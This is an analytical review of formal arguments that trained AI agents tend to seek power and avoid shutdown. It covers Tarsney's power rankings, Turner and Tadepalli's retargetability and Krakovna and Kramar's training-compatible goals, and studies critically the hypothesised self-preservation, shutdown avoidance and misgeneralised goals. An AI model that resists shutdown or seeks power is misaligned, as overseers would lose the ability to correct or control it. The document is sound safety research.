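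Gallow also finds a bias towards options that lead to more choices later, which agrees with Turner's results. Each of Pac-Man's 1,000 later endings is better than immediate death only half the time, but staying alive is the better choice if even one of them is. The third bias is towards preserving one's desires. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fears about superintelligence weakly at best.

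A bias towards keeping options open does not necessarily lead an agent to disempower humans. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering them could remove options, because it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

### A ranking of power with gaps

Tarsney defends a limited form of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. He assumes that every rearrangement of the agent's utilities is equally likely and that no range of utilities has probability zero. Under these assumptions, if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second.

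This rarely settles a real choice, since most options rule out something that others allow. Tarsney therefore allows relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. If one position's lotteries include a relabelled copy of another's, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first position. This applies to Pac-Man's choice, because each later ending is a relabelled copy of immediate death.

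But relabelling doesn't rank every pair of positions either. Tarsney proves this with a choice that we can work through for ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, while each of the rest has a probability of 1/12. Which is better depends on how the agent's utilities are spread:

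| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, nine worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Both preferences stay the same however the utilities are shuffled among the outcomes. So no measure of power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. We first need to know something about how agents of the relevant kind come to have their utilities.

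Tarsney concludes that the claim about power is partly true but may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, for instance in a world where many agents compete and seeking power is dangerous. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is attractive under nearly every goal, so gaps in the ranking matter less.

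He also leaves open the possibility that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and he offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems are close to random. But he thinks a prediction with low accuracy could still be alarming, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about".

### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli try to do without the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any procedure that takes some input θ, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if the same rearrangement of θ makes it more likely to choose from B than from A whenever it was originally more likely to choose from A.

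Theorem 3.6 extends the n-to-one majority described earlier to any procedure of this kind, provided that there are n such rearrangements, all are permitted, and no two ever produce the same input. The proof only counts inputs, so it holds even for procedures that make bad decisions.

Several very different rules meet the basic definition in the Pac-Man game with three endings, where A is death and B contains the cherry and the apple:

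| Rule | How often it leads to death | Retargetable to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ending with the highest utility | 2 of 6 arrangements | Yes |
| Choose the ending with the lowest utility | 2 of 6 arrangements | Yes |
| Choose an ending at random | Probability 1/3 for every input | Yes |
| Take a number from 1 to 6 and die only if it is 1 | 1 of 6 inputs | Yes |
| Always choose death | Every input | No |

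Random choice qualifies trivially because it is never more likely to lead to death than to survival, so there is nothing to retarget. The stubborn rule in the last row fails because its choice doesn't depend on its input, so rearranging the input can't change what it does.

The definition is so broad that the theorem's conclusion can mean very little. A player that picks endings at random isn't pursuing anything, but it usually survives because more endings follow survival.

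The result also depends on what the program bases its choice on. *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with a choice of five actions (up, down, left, right and jump). Turner and Tadepalli assume that the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If a program picks the action with the highest immediate reward, inputs that favour one of the other four actions outnumber those that favour going down by at least four to one. The same holds for a program that learns the rewards by trying the actions and then picks the one it estimates to be best. But if a program chooses according to where the player will end up, most reward functions favour going down, because the player must stay alive to reach most of the later outcomes. All three programs are retargetable, but only the last tends to keep the player alive.

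### Learning to leave the first room

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the definition to reinforcement learning, taking θ to be the reward function used in training. An algorithm is retargetable if changing that function changes what the trained agent does. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the trained agent stays there whatever weights the designer gives to keys, swords, torches and amulets. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that can explore much more of the game, is probably retargetable.

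From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced methods will tend to produce agents that seek power. They describe their treatment of the game as semi-formal. They compare the two algorithms by reasoning about how well each one explores, and give no estimate of how often agents trained on many different reward functions would leave the room.

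Limited exploration reduces the share of reward functions for which a Pac-Man player goes right. Suppose the player knows what happens if it goes left, has discovered k of the 1,000 later endings, and heads for the best ending it knows. With continuous IID rewards and γ = 1, it goes right for k/(k + 1) of reward functions, which is 50% for k = 1, 91% for k = 10 and 99% for k = 100.

A player may also have every reason to survive and still play badly. If it makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its encounters with ghosts, its chance of surviving 100 encounters is about 37%.

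Turner and Tadepalli expect small departures from optimality to stop mattering with enough computation. They conjecture that, under fairly mild conditions, a procedure that converges to one with an n-to-one majority will have the same majority after some finite time. Those conditions would have to deal with ties, because two options that are equally good in the limit may differ slightly at every earlier stage, and those differences could all favour the same side.

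### What reward does in training

In his May 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later he added a note to his earlier essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still considered the essay's narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He thought it gave readers a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

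In the theory of optimal policies, the agent tries to maximise reward, but in training, reward is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent. Many systems learn by policy gradients, in which a neural network assigns a probability to each possible move, and after a game the algorithm adjusts the network so that moves followed by high reward become more likely. The trained network can play without receiving any reward. It has habits that earned reward in the past, but it may or may not have a goal of earning reward.

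The two pictures can lead to very different predictions. Suppose one Pac-Man screen has a reward of a million, but the program never reaches that screen in training. The optimal policy goes straight to it. The trained network is the same as if the screen had no reward, because that reward was never used to adjust it. Turner and Tadepalli had already made this point about *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards outside the first room can't affect an agent that never leaves it.

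In his note, Turner does not reject all the later theory. He wrote that the work on retargetability had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. That work requires only a connection between the reward function used in training and what the trained agent does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that goals inside the agent provide this connection, and that different training rewards would produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

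### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer such an argument under strong assumptions. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training and that this goal works like a reward function, though not necessarily the one its designers used. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They also assume that training picks the agent's goal at random from this set.

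The trained agent then enters a new state in which it can shut down or do something else. From this state it can no longer reach any state it visited in training. The proof is again a swap:

1. Suppose the learned reward function makes shutting down optimal.
2. Swap the reward of shutdown with that of another unseen state, one that the agent can reach and keep returning to.
3. The agent's behaviour in training is still optimal, because the swap involves only unseen states. The new function therefore belongs to the same set.
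4. If the discount factor is high enough for the expected discounted visits to the other state to exceed 1, avoiding shutdown is now better.

With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals.

The third step needs an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar don't state. If an action the agent rejected in training would have led to an unseen state, moving a high reward to that state could make the rejected action optimal. The swapped reward function would then no longer fit the training. The argument works if the agent can't reach the rearranged states from the ones it visited in training.

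Krakovna and Kramar also model shutdown differently from Turner. In the Pac-Man example, the agent receives the game-over screen's reward at every step forever, whereas here it receives the shutdown reward only once. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, so carrying on has an advantage. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a single state in which the agent can stay, with γ = 0.99 and both rewards uniform between 0 and 1. Staying is worth 100 times that state's reward, so shutting down is better for only 0.5% of reward functions, although the theorem allows up to half. If rewards can be negative, shutting down can have the advantage instead. For example, if every state has a reward of −1, an agent that shuts down receives −1 only once, while an agent that carries on receives it at every step.

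The most doubtful assumption is that the goal is chosen at random. Krakovna and Kramar's example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training, so the example shows that an agent can learn a goal its designers did not intend.

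The trained agent carried over a simple feature of the levels it had seen, which we would not expect if its reward function were chosen at random from those compatible with training. Behaviour in training does not constrain the rewards of states that are cut off from the training levels, so a randomly chosen function would give the new levels rewards unrelated to the old ones. The agent would then head for whichever place had the highest reward.

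Thorstad describes other trained agents that went wrong in similar ways. One had learned to open chests with keys, and in places with many keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and it deforested new environments by continuing to cut trees down as fast as possible. Thorstad thinks such errors will become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the examples involve very simple agents.

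These experiments were not designed to measure how often agents trained on many different reward functions avoid death or shutdown, so they don't provide a figure to compare with the 99.9% for Pac-Man. The agents appear to have learned goals based on a few features that accompanied reward in training, such as keys, trees and the end of a level. This suggests that a better estimate of whether such an agent will avoid a ghost would start by counting over the features it might have learned to pursue. The result could be far from the one for arbitrary rewards on screens. An agent that has learned to collect keys, for example, has a reason to survive as long as there are keys left to collect.
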